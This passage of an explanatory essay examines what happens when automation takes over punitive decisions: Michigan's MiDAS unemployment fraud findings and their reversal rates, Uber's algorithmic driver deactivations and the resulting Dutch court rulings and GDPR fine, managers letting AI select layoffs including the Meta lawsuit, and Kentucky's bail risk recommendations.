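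The agency then turned to findings that its staff had helped make. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final results that August.

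| Review | How the agency had made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| January to May 2017 | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | Resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The reversal rate for the computer's findings fell from 93 to 85 per cent because the final group was much larger. If that group included all the findings from the first review, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the 17,768 findings added since. The agency doesn't seem to have had a settled definition of an automated finding. In its final count, the computer had resolved 64 per cent of the findings, but the court reports an agency estimate that only about 14.8 per cent were potentially "auto-adjudicated".

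A reversal also didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat, though it had an interest in saying so. The 93 per cent is the share of fraud findings that the agency couldn't support, and some people cleared of fraud may still have had to repay benefits.

### What did the investigators add?

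Eighty-five per cent of the findings made without an investigator were bad, compared with 44 per cent of those made with one. The two groups of cases were probably quite different, so involving an investigator may not explain the whole gap.

The reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply. Federal monitors reported that most of the fraud cases they examined were automated decisions of this kind. Suppose that 73 per cent of the computer's findings and none of the investigators' rested only on a failure to reply, and that reviewers reversed 44 per cent of the other findings in each group. They would then have reversed 85 per cent of the computer's findings and 44 per cent of the investigators', and the whole difference would come from people who hadn't replied.

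Michigan is an extreme case, because staff also treated silence as fraud. Michelle Davison didn't answer a questionnaire sent to an address where she had probably stopped living. After a later notice to the same address came back undelivered, she gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. The agency found her guilty of fraud, and an examiner swore that he had decided the case himself and that his manager had approved the decision. She won her appeal in 2017.

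Other staff did even less. They could enter a claimant's written answers or click to record that none had arrived, and when they decided a case they used the same logic trees as the software. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee entered answers that were two years old and opened the investigation, and the system closed it automatically about four hours later. But one employee testified that she saw no evidence of automation in his file, and another swore that she had made the decision. These claimants were suing the state, so their cases may not be typical. Investigators may have given more attention to the 22,589 findings referred to them.

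The investigators also had poor evidence. Wage averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in the May 2017 figures. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers didn't. Without these reversals, the reversal rate for cases with staff involvement would have been only about 13 per cent. An investigator couldn't have worked out from an average which weeks someone had worked, but might have found out by calling the employer. Another 15 per cent of the reversals came after the agency reached claimants and got new information from them.

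Government Technology reports that appeal rulings and internal records pointed to problems with data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Officials wouldn't confirm or deny this. If the data was wrong, it caused some of the false findings, whether or not automation also removed the staff's restraint.

The agency was also reviewing its own work, under pressure from courts, politicians and the federal government, and it reviewed many of the computer's cases a year before the others. It left out 4,955 findings that people had already taken through appeals. The 41 percentage points are therefore a poor estimate of the difference investigators made. The true difference is probably smaller, because the computer made so many of its findings when claimants hadn't replied, though it could be larger if the agency sent its investigators the hardest cases. A fairer comparison would use only cases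 in which the claimant had replied and the employer had reported weekly pay.

### More findings and more money

Michigan House Democrats' *House Dems rail against bill plundering unemployment fund* says the state began almost 27,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than double the number in 2012, with penalties of $57 million. The source is partisan, but the agency's own figures also imply a high volume. The reviewed and appealed findings total 67,739, or about 3,000 a month.

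Part of the increase was probably temporary. The House Fiscal Agency's *Contingent Fund Penalty and Interest Transfer to General Fund* (2016) says that the unemployment agency had cleared a backlog of cases, which brought in one-time revenue. The software could review many old claims because it could go back six years, so greater capacity explains some of the rise even if the staff's reluctance had never limited the number of fraud findings.

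The extra cases made more work for the judges who hear appeals. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

Revenue is another possible explanation. Penalties and interest go into a special account, and Gielczyk's figures show how it grew.

| Year to 30 September | Revenue, $ million | Balance at end of year, $ million |
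|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 13.1 | 18.8 |
| 2011 | 16.7 | 3.1 |
| 2012 | 18.5 | 10.3 |
| 2013 | 26.7 | 35.1 |
| 2014 | 29.4 | 63.5 |
| 2015 | 47.7 | 110.0 |
| 2016 | 61.0 | 159.5 |
| 2017 | 31.2 | 159.9 |
| 2018 | 44.5 | 160.1 |

MiDAS started on the first day of the 2014 financial year. The account's revenue had already doubled by then, and it rose only 10 per cent in the system's first year. The account also receives penalties paid by employers, and Gielczyk says nobody knows how much of the increase came from people wrongly accused of fraud. Revenue was highest in the year after the agency stopped automated findings, perhaps because seizing wages and tax refunds takes time.

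The state certainly wanted to collect more. The House Fiscal Agency attributes the account's growing balance partly to changes in the law that cut eligibility and strengthened recovery of improper payments. But until 2015 the state could spend the account only on running the agency, and it spent about $1.1 million a year this way in 2014 and 2015. Legislators then allowed the state to spend the account on job training, and later moved $10 million from it into the general budget. The money therefore better explains why politicians might have liked the system once it was running than why the agency built it.

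### Switching it off and paying for it

The agency's staff helped to end the automated findings. The court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* says that the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the feature switched off around August 2015 after staff warned her that it was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules but that his advice "went unheeded". In September 2015 Moffett-Massey was still telling the US Department of Labor that federal rules didn't forbid automated findings, but in November the department formally concluded that the findings broke federal law. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state moved her to another job in January 2017.

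The February 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, required the agency to review its automated fraud findings, and the agency chose to review its other fraud findings as well. By August it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Bauserman had sued in state court in September 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that he had sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in 2019. In July 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights when no other adequate remedy exists. The state agreed that October to settle the case for $20 million.

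Officials faced less risk of personal liability. In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims against them. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court reasoned that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything, and that no earlier case had clearly established that these protections were inadequate.

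### After people took over again

Michigan kept MiDAS but now requires a person to make the decision, and a later law forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer found. Laws passed in 2017 also cut the penalties. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) gives later figures for cases of unreported pay or work.

| Year | Cases opened | Fraud penalties | Penalties per case opened |
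|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,506 | $36,756 | $8 |
| 2019 | 7,782 | $372,250 | $48 |
| 2022 | 14,899 | $3,941,645 | $265 |
| 2023, to about early December | 30,938 | $12,474,874 | $403 |

The 2018 average of $8 a case is so low that staff must rarely have found fraud, even allowing for lower penalties and cases still open. By 2023 the average was about 50 times higher, although people made the decisions in both years. The agency attributes the increase to checks against other government databases and better responses from employers, and the pandemic had also produced many more suspicious claims. Better evidence could justify much of the increase, but these figures don't show how many of the new findings were right.

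Later evidence on accuracy is mostly about the opposite mistake. In 2023, state auditors found that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4 per cent of the time and might have missed $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The agency replied that it had never programmed MiDAS to add penalties to claims under the federal pandemic programmes.

An outside review estimated that the agency also paid $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion to likely impostors between March and October 2020. The agency had moved its entire investigations division to other work in March 2020, and for six weeks that spring a programming error allowed it to pay some claims before its fraud-screening software had checked them. The payments did not result from investigators being too reluctant to accuse people.

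## Firing by app and choosing layoffs with AI

Michigan's consultants wanted to overcome the examiners' reluctance to punish people. Many managers are similarly reluctant to fire someone, and researchers have studied how firing people affects them. Software can now do parts of this task. Ride-hailing companies have used it to deactivate drivers, which means closing their accounts, and some managers ask AI whom to lay off.

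### What firing costs the manager

The management scholars Andrew Molinsky and Joshua Margolis use the term "necessary evil" for a task that requires people to hurt someone as part of their job, for the sake of a greater good. For *Navigating the Bind of Necessary Evils* (2008), they interviewed managers who had laid people off, as well as doctors, police officers and addiction counsellors. Some coped by detaching themselves, but others stayed emotionally involved and tried to be kind to the person they had to hurt.

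Judith Clair and Ronald Dufresne's *Playing the Grim Reaper* (2004) describes how employees who helped carry out a downsizing distanced themselves, emotionally and physically, from the people losing their jobs. So managers were finding ways to reduce their own distress at firing people long before they had AI to help them.

Giving out layoff notices may also harm managers' health. Leon Grunberg, Sarah Moore and Edward Greenberg surveyed 410 managers for *Managers' Reactions to Implementing Layoffs* (2006). Those who had personally given out layoff notices reported more health problems, worse sleep and a stronger wish to quit. They may have worked in the departments under the most strain, which could explain part of the difference.

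In 1998 the physician Murray Mittleman reported on interviews with 791 working people who had recently had heart attacks. Their risk of a heart attack was about twice as high in the week after they fired someone. The study compared each person with themselves at other times, so the result doesn't just reflect unhealthier lives among managers who fire people. But few people fire anyone in a given week, so the estimate probably rests on a small number of patients, and patients looking for a cause may have been more likely to recall a firing.

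This research supports the idea that firing people is hard on the person who does it. It provides much less evidence about restraint, because most of the people studied had gone through with the task. A manager who couldn't face firing a weak employee wouldn't be among those who gave out notices.

A manager who lets software rank employees for layoffs may still have to tell people in person that they have lost their jobs. When an app deactivates a driver's account, the driver gets a message, and nobody at the company has to speak to them.

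### Two reviewers in Kraków

Uber used software called ERAF to look for fraud by its drivers, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the later litigation by the law firm BDK Advokati. The software applied dozens of rules. Uber said that two members of its risk team then examined each case, and that its protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's findings. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that both had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver.

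Having two people review each deactivation could be a good safeguard if they judge independently. Suppose the software flags 100 innocent drivers, and each reviewer recognises half of the drivers they look at as innocent. The first reviewer clears 50 and the second clears 25 of the remaining 50, so 25 innocent drivers lose their accounts. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, 50 lose their accounts. If both always agree with the software, all 100 lose their accounts, and Uber can still truthfully say that two people approved every deactivation.

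Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. They argued that software alone had made the decision, which European privacy law restricts. Uber had told all four that its decision was final, and only one had received a message describing the alleged fraud.

In March 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's staff had been meaningfully involved, without testing Uber's account. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers hadn't contested Uber's description of its risk team (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

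A month later, in a separate case, the court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers within a week because an algorithm had dismissed them, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). This time Uber hadn't defended itself, so the court heard only the drivers' side. The two rulings, which look contradictory, each mainly reflect what one side had failed to dispute.

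The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of the risk team in Kraków, Poland, more closely when it decided the four drivers' appeal in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber failed to show that the team's investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures of the team talking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

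The appeal court ruled that Uber had made fully automated decisions about three of the drivers. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before deactivating the account. The ruling overturned the earlier finding that people had been involved, according to Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer.

The judgment is strong evidence that Uber couldn't document its reviewers' deliberation, but weaker evidence that they never deliberated. The judges also weren't deciding whether the drivers had committed fraud. If all three had, the software would have reached the right result through an unlawful process.

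The court had good reason to give weight to the interview. A reviewer who talks to a driver has to spend time on the case, may hear an innocent explanation, and has to face someone who is about to lose their income. But an interview can be a formality, and a careful reviewer might use trip records to clear a driver without calling anyone.

Uber could have supported its case by showing how many flagged drivers its team had cleared. A team that cleared a third of them clearly wasn't just accepting the software's flags, whereas if it cleared nobody, either the software was almost perfect or the reviewers were approving every flag. Figures on successful appeals would have been less useful, as they were for the insurers.

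### From €584,000 to €825 million

The appeal court also ordered Uber to tell drivers which factors led to its decisions and how much weight each factor carried in general. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The second objection is reasonable, since a driver who knows which pattern triggers an investigation can avoid it. But the court found that withholding everything was disproportionate.

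In October 2023 a lower court ruled that Uber still hadn't complied in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had supplied more information about its human review but nothing useful about the automated profiling. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, or 146 days' worth. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records the same figures.

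The judge suggested that Uber might be withholding information because it didn't want to reveal how its business worked. Fear of blame may be another reason, since a company that describes its automated process in detail makes it easier for the next driver to sue.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began in 2020, when the French human rights group La Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French privacy regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

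The authority examined Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022. It found that Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. "Drivers were deactivated without warning," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

Uber said it would appeal the fine. In a Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*, the company called it disproportionate. Uber said its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that its policies included human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension.

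If the suspensions were brief, Uber could reasonably have used a low standard of evidence for them, as a bank does when it blocks a card for an hour to check a purchase. But a suspended driver can't earn anything through the app. A driver who makes €100 a day loses €50 if Uber resolves the matter by lunchtime and €1,000 if it takes ten working days. Knowing how long suspensions typically lasted, and what share ended with the driver cleared, would therefore help a lot in judging whether Uber's threshold was fair.

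Permanently deactivating a driver for low ratings is harder to defend if nobody reviews the case. The ratings come from passengers, who probably don't think of tapping stars after a ride as voting on someone's job. Once enough of them give low ratings, the driver can lose the work without anyone deciding on it, so no passenger feels responsible for the dismissal and no manager has to justify it.

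The fine puts some of the cost back on the company. If half an hour of a reviewer's time costs €15, then €825 million would pay for 55 million half-hour reviews. A company that expected a fine of this size would find it much cheaper to hire reviewers, though they might not look closely at each case.

### What European law requires

These cases depend on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The appeal court found that losing an Uber account has both kinds of effect, because the driver loses a contract as well as income.

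Companies can still automate such decisions in some cases, such as when it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. They must then let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

An obvious way around the word "solely" is to add a person at the end of the process. European regulators anticipated this. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Uber rulings, cites their guidelines, under which human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

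Metikoš still sees a gap, because the appeal court decided that people have a right to an explanation under the GDPR's access rules only when a decision is fully automated. If software does most of the work but an employee has the final say, the person affected may get no explanation of how the software influenced the decision. Metikoš prefers the view of Austria's privacy regulator, which granted a request for such information in 2020 even though the decision wasn't fully automated.

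If a member of Uber's risk team had briefly phoned each of the three drivers who won in Amsterdam before closing their accounts, Uber might have avoided both the finding that it broke Article 22 and the duty to explain its algorithm. The drivers would have had a chance to speak, but might have known too little about the accusation to answer it.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, goes further for people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review.

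The directive also tries to protect the people who oversee these systems. They must have the training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms can't dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. The case managers at naviHealth had no such protection and risked discipline if their patients' stays differed too much from the algorithm's forecast.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there has been little time to see whether it reduces wrongful deactivations. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for each decision. Uber already claimed to have two people reviewing every fraud case, so the directive's effect will depend largely on whether regulators ask for evidence of what such reviewers do.

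### Would people hand over a layoff?

Uber chose automation for its staff, but some managers may want it for themselves. Freisinger and Schneider studied this with two experiments and a set of interviews in *Only a Coward hides behind AI?* (2021), a version of which later appeared in the *European Management Journal*.

In the first experiment, participants imagined that a site was closing and they had to choose which employees to dismiss. Some were deciding in their own job, while others were standing in for a colleague who was ill. They could leave the choice to an AI system trained to make the best rational decision. According to Stol.it, an Italian news site that publishes in German, 58.5 per cent of those deciding in their own job were willing to let the AI choose, compared with 49.3 per cent of the stand-ins.

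In both groups, about half or more were willing to let AI choose who would lose their job. In the earlier charity experiments, most people kept the decision even when they could give it to an AI. Deciding on a layoff may be more unpleasant than deciding on a donation, or describing the AI as rational may have made it more attractive. People may also find it easier to hand over a decision about an imaginary layoff than a real one.

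The gap of about nine points between the groups fits the idea that people delegate to escape responsibility, because someone making a decision in their own job has more responsibility to escape. FHV's *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), a summary from Schneider's university, instead says that people who decide on behalf of others are more restrained because they feel responsible towards them. Another, simpler possibility is that stand-ins doubt they have the authority to give a colleague's decision to a machine.

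The second experiment tested whether people would accept a dismissal decided by a human or by an AI. Freisinger and Schneider found that those affected didn't generally prefer a human, and 36 per cent accepted the AI's decision. In interviews, some participants said the AI was fair and better able to analyse large amounts of data. They also saw it as a relief for managers, as Danaher might have expected, and didn't necessarily object to that.

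But in the interviews, 56 per cent rejected the AI's decisions as "heartless". Participants didn't trust it to judge what a dismissal would mean to someone, and they complained that it couldn't take personal responsibility, as they expected a human decision-maker to do. This is close to Susienka's view that people deserve to have someone stand behind a serious judgment about them.

Neither experiment tested restraint. The site was closing anyway, so delegating to the AI wouldn't increase the number of people dismissed. The experiments also could not show whether participants would choose people on weaker grounds with the AI than without it.

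### What managers say they do

Two companies that help people write CVs have surveyed American managers about using AI in decisions about staff. Both benefit from the publicity that alarming figures attract, so the results are best taken as a rough guide.

Resume Builder surveyed 1,342 managers in 2025. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* reports that 65 per cent used AI at work, and that 94 per cent of those used it in decisions about their direct reports. About a fifth of these seem to have said they let AI make decisions without human input. That would be about 164 people, or 12 per cent of all the managers surveyed.

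The survey doesn't show which decisions these managers left to AI. Axios points out that they might have been using it to organise notes for a performance review, or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next. Letting software choose who gets a small bonus is also very different from letting it choose who gets fired.

The 2026 survey, by ResumeTemplates.com, asked more directly about dismissals. It covered 1,000 managers, all of whom used AI at work. HR Dive reports that 59 per cent used AI when deciding whom to lay off and 58 per cent when deciding whom to fire. Comparing these figures with the 2025 results can't show a trend, because the 2026 survey left out managers who don't use AI.

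Forty-three per cent said they at least occasionally let AI make layoff decisions unsupervised, and 17 per cent did so often or all the time. Yet 91 per cent said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with. If both questions went to the same people, at least 34 per cent gave both answers. A manager can't disagree with a recommendation they haven't looked at, so the promise to override it does little to protect employees in those cases.

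The survey also asked what managers tell the AI to consider when they use it to help with layoffs.

| Factor | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| Performance and productivity scores | 80% |
| Attendance | 57% |
| Salary or cost | 42% |
| Tenure | 32% |
| Frequent sick days or medical leave | 31% |
| Paid time off | 23% |
| Age | 14% |

American law bans employers from discriminating against workers because of their age, a disability or protected medical leave. Some managers may have mentioned sick leave so that the AI would make allowances for it. But if many wanted to count it against people, their instructions were as explicit as those of the participants who wrote rules for cheating at dice. The survey doesn't show whether the managers would have used the same factors without AI.

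Managers who are more confident in the software seem to check it less. Among those who were confident about AI's layoff decisions, 80 per cent let it work unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 52 per cent of those who were only somewhat confident. Testing could justify less supervision, but 58 per cent of managers couldn't confirm that their company had tested its AI for bias, and another 23 per cent said it hadn't.

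### The lawsuit against Meta

In May 2026 Meta told nearly 8,000 employees, about a tenth of its workforce, that they were losing their jobs. On 13 July, 26 of them sued. They allege that Meta used AI tools to help select them, and that the tools disadvantaged people who had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. Carrier Management (2026) says this appears to be the first case against a major American company over the alleged use of AI to carry out layoffs.

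The complaint alleges that Meta used several systems to score and rank staff, including an AI assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' messages and documents, and productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content and browser history. Meta also allegedly tracked how much employees used AI. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that Meta didn't rely on "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work".

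The employees say Meta didn't pause these measurements while people were on leave. That could distort a ranking. If one employee completes 105 tasks a week but works only 36 weeks because of medical leave, she finishes 3,780 tasks in the year. Another who completes 90 a week and works 48 weeks finishes 4,320. A program that compares annual totals would rank the first employee lower, even though she does more in each week she works.

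A manager who knew about the leave could correct this mistake, as could a programmer by dividing each total by the number of weeks worked. If the software made such a mistake at Meta, the first problem would be bad information. Automation would also have removed a restraint if managers accepted the ranking because they no longer had to look closely at the people on it.

Meta denies the claims. "Workforce management and organizational decisions were and are made by people, not AI," a spokesperson said in Claims Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Using AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions* (2026). Meta also gave the court a sworn statement from Linh Doan, a human resources director. According to Sellers's *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (2026), Doan said that business leaders chose whom to lay off using neutral criteria such as job level, tenure, location,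 skills and past performance ratings.

Both sides could be partly right. The employees say that performance reviews depended partly on how much people had adopted AI. If so, a leader could make every choice without opening an AI tool and still use ratings that the software had influenced. Meta's statement that people made the decisions wouldn't show how much those people knew about where the ratings came from.

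On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs. To get an emergency order, the employees had to show that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money couldn't later repair. He found that they could recover lost pay, health coverage and shares if they won in arbitration, a private process that their contracts require for most disputes. He was less sure about four employees on work visas, who had 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He asked for more information about them.

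Orrick also said that the case raised "serious questions" about its merits. But the employees had trouble proving their case because they "were not in the rooms where it happened", as he put it in a passage quoted in Reuters' *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026). A patient denied coverage can at least challenge a decision about their own treatment, but someone selected for a layoff may not know how the company compared them with their colleagues.

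The case has since moved further in Meta's favour. At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to get a longer-lasting order protecting their jobs and benefits (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He didn't think the evidence showed that they would probably win, and he thought arbitration was a better place for their claims.

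In arbitration, the employees can ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. The audit could compare the scores of people who took leave with those of similar colleagues who didn't and, if the software ranked employees, check how often managers departed from its ranking. But arbitration is confidential, so the public may never see the results.

### Does automation lead to more firings?

No study seems to show that automation makes employers fire more people or fire them on weaker grounds, so the question remains open. There is fairly good evidence that managers find firing distressing, and some evidence that they would let AI do it for them.

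It is hard to tell from ride-hailing whether automating dismissals removes restraint. Uber has managed drivers by app from the start, so there is no earlier rate, from a time when human supervisors dismissed drivers one at a time, to compare with the new one. A traditional taxi company isn't a fair comparison either, since it may have hired its drivers more carefully.

In large layoffs, executives often decide how many jobs to cut before anyone chooses the people, as Meta apparently did when it announced cuts of about 10 per cent. Software that selects names can't increase that number by itself. It might encourage executives to announce larger cuts by making it less work to choose 8,000 people, but a company that wants to save money has other reasons to cut jobs.

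Dismissals for poor performance would be easier to study, because a manager can decide not to fire anyone. If a retailer introduced the same software in different shops at different times, researchers could compare dismissal rates before and after, and have outsiders review a random sample of the cases. They would need to count the weak employees whom managers kept as well as the good ones they fired.

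The closest thing to such a study comes from Chicago's public schools and doesn't involve AI. In 2004 a new contract let principals dismiss teachers in their first few years for any reason, without the usual documentation and hearings. In *Do Principals Fire the Worst Teachers?* (2011), the economist Brian Jacob found that principals were more likely to dismiss teachers who were often absent or whose pupils had made less progress. This suggests that at least some of the decisions had reasonable grounds, though teachers' demographic characteristics also seemed to influence principals.

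Jacob also found that many principals dismissed nobody, even in some of the worst schools. The contract had removed much of the paperwork, but principals still had to deal with the teacher and with colleagues who might be upset. That may have deterred some principals, or they may have had trouble finding replacements. Software that also selected the teachers to dismiss and notified them could have a larger effect than the contract did.

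In a related study, Jacob estimated that the policy reduced teachers' absences by about 10 per cent. Pupils presumably benefited from having their usual teacher more often. The old procedures had protected teachers from unfair dismissal, but they had also protected some who weren't turning up, which was bad for their pupils.

### When reluctance protects favourites

Managers find it harder to fire a friend than a stranger, and harder to fire someone who will shout than someone who will leave quietly. Their reluctance therefore protects some employees more than others, and the employees it protects most aren't necessarily those with the weakest case against them.

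When the number of layoffs is fixed, a manager's distress about firing people can only shift the harm from some workers to others. Suppose a manager has to cut two people from a team of 20. The two weakest performers are close friends of hers, so she can't bring herself to choose them, and two better workers lose their jobs instead. She may have deliberated for weeks and lost sleep over the decision, but her distress made the grounds for the dismissals worse without reducing their number.

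In *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (2009), Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul found that managers on a British fruit farm who earned a fixed wage favoured workers they had social connections with, regardless of ability. After the farm began paying them bonuses for productivity, the managers favoured the most able workers instead.

The farm study was about help at work, not dismissals, but it suggests that favouritism depends partly on what it costs the manager. The bonus corrected the favouritism without any software. It also made managers care more about output, which would both help and harm a good worker who had been ill.

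Some people in Freisinger and Schneider's interviews thought AI was fair. Friendship doesn't sway an algorithm directly, but the algorithm often has to rely on ratings that managers wrote. Lynda Gratton, a professor at London Business School, told Axios that even an accurate system "replicates any bias already in the system". If the manager of the 20-person team had given her two friends good reviews, software using those reviews would spare them too. A company could use keystrokes or AI usage instead, but people who have been on leave may then rank at the bottom, as the Meta employees allege.

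## Bail decisions, where the judge's personal cost favours detention

A manager who dislikes firing people will probably fire fewer of them, but a judge who fears blame may jail more people. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The judge may release the defendant without requiring money or set bail, a sum the defendant must post before leaving jail. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them.

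Judges are supposed to set the lowest bail that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. They often decide within minutes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how police in Kentucky arrested Keith White in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and they are more likely to plead guilty while they are there.

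### Blame for releasing, none for detaining

Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody will know if the judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, because a person in jail can't prove it. McKay points out that lenders have a similar problem, since they never learn whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid the loan.

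Elections provide good evidence that personal risk pushes judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports on judges who received an algorithm's advice on whom to release. Those up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct, meaning new arrests and missed court dates, changed little, so the extra detentions seem to have done little for public safety. These were competitive partisan elections, and judges with safer jobs may worry less.

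### Kentucky's natural experiment

Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants' risk since 1976. The version it introduced in March 2011 had 12 yes-or-no questions, and a clerk could have added up the points by hand. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court employee interviewed the defendant, worked out the score and phoned a judge. The employee could tell the judge the risk level but not the exact score.

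From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the risk formula stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright used the change as a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control create groups that can be compared. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. About 90 per cent were low or moderate risk, yet judges had released only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail before the law.

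Albright compared how bail decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants over the same months. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Lenient bail, meaning release with no money required, rose by 15 percentage points for the low- and moderate-risk group, from 31 per cent.

A second comparison looked at defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those who scored 13 got the lenient recommendation and those who scored 14 didn't, though they were almost equally risky. Before the law, judges were already more lenient with defendants just below the cut-off, by 6.5 percentage points, perhaps because "moderate" sounds better than "high". After the law the gap was 12.7 percentage points, so the recommendation seems to have added 6.2.

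The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already considered it in about 80 per cent of cases, and that the recommendation alone raised the share of people getting lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 per cent of people at the cut-off had been getting lenient bail, so this is a rise of 30 to 40 per cent. The estimate in the March 2024 version of the paper, Albright (2024), was a 50 per cent rise.

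| Defendants | Lenient bail without the recommendation | Increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 |
| Score of 0, charged with a misdemeanour | 66% | About 15 |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10 |
| At the cut-off, after the adjustment | 16% | 4.6–6.2 |

The second row is the most convincing. Its defendants had a settled address, no criminal record and no other case pending, and faced only a minor charge. Any judge could tell they were low risk, so the label added no information, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 points.

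### Did the recommendation give judges cover?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. Albright told McKay that if a released defendant committed a crime, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

In Albright's model, a judge weighs how much they mind jailing someone against how much they mind being blamed for releasing them, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a judge minds the blame ten times as much as jailing someone, and 60 per cent of people given money bail can't pay it. The judge will then set money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 6 per cent, because 6 per cent of ten equals 60 per cent of one. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 12 per cent, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant.

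In this model, lowering the judge's personal cost increases restraint, the opposite of what critics of automation would expect. But the study gives stronger evidence that new information didn't cause the change than that judges wanted protection from blame. It recorded judges' decisions but not their reasons, and some may simply have thought they should do what the legislature asked. A larger effect among judges about to face an election would suggest that they wanted protection, since an upcoming election should make little difference to judges who were just being obedient.

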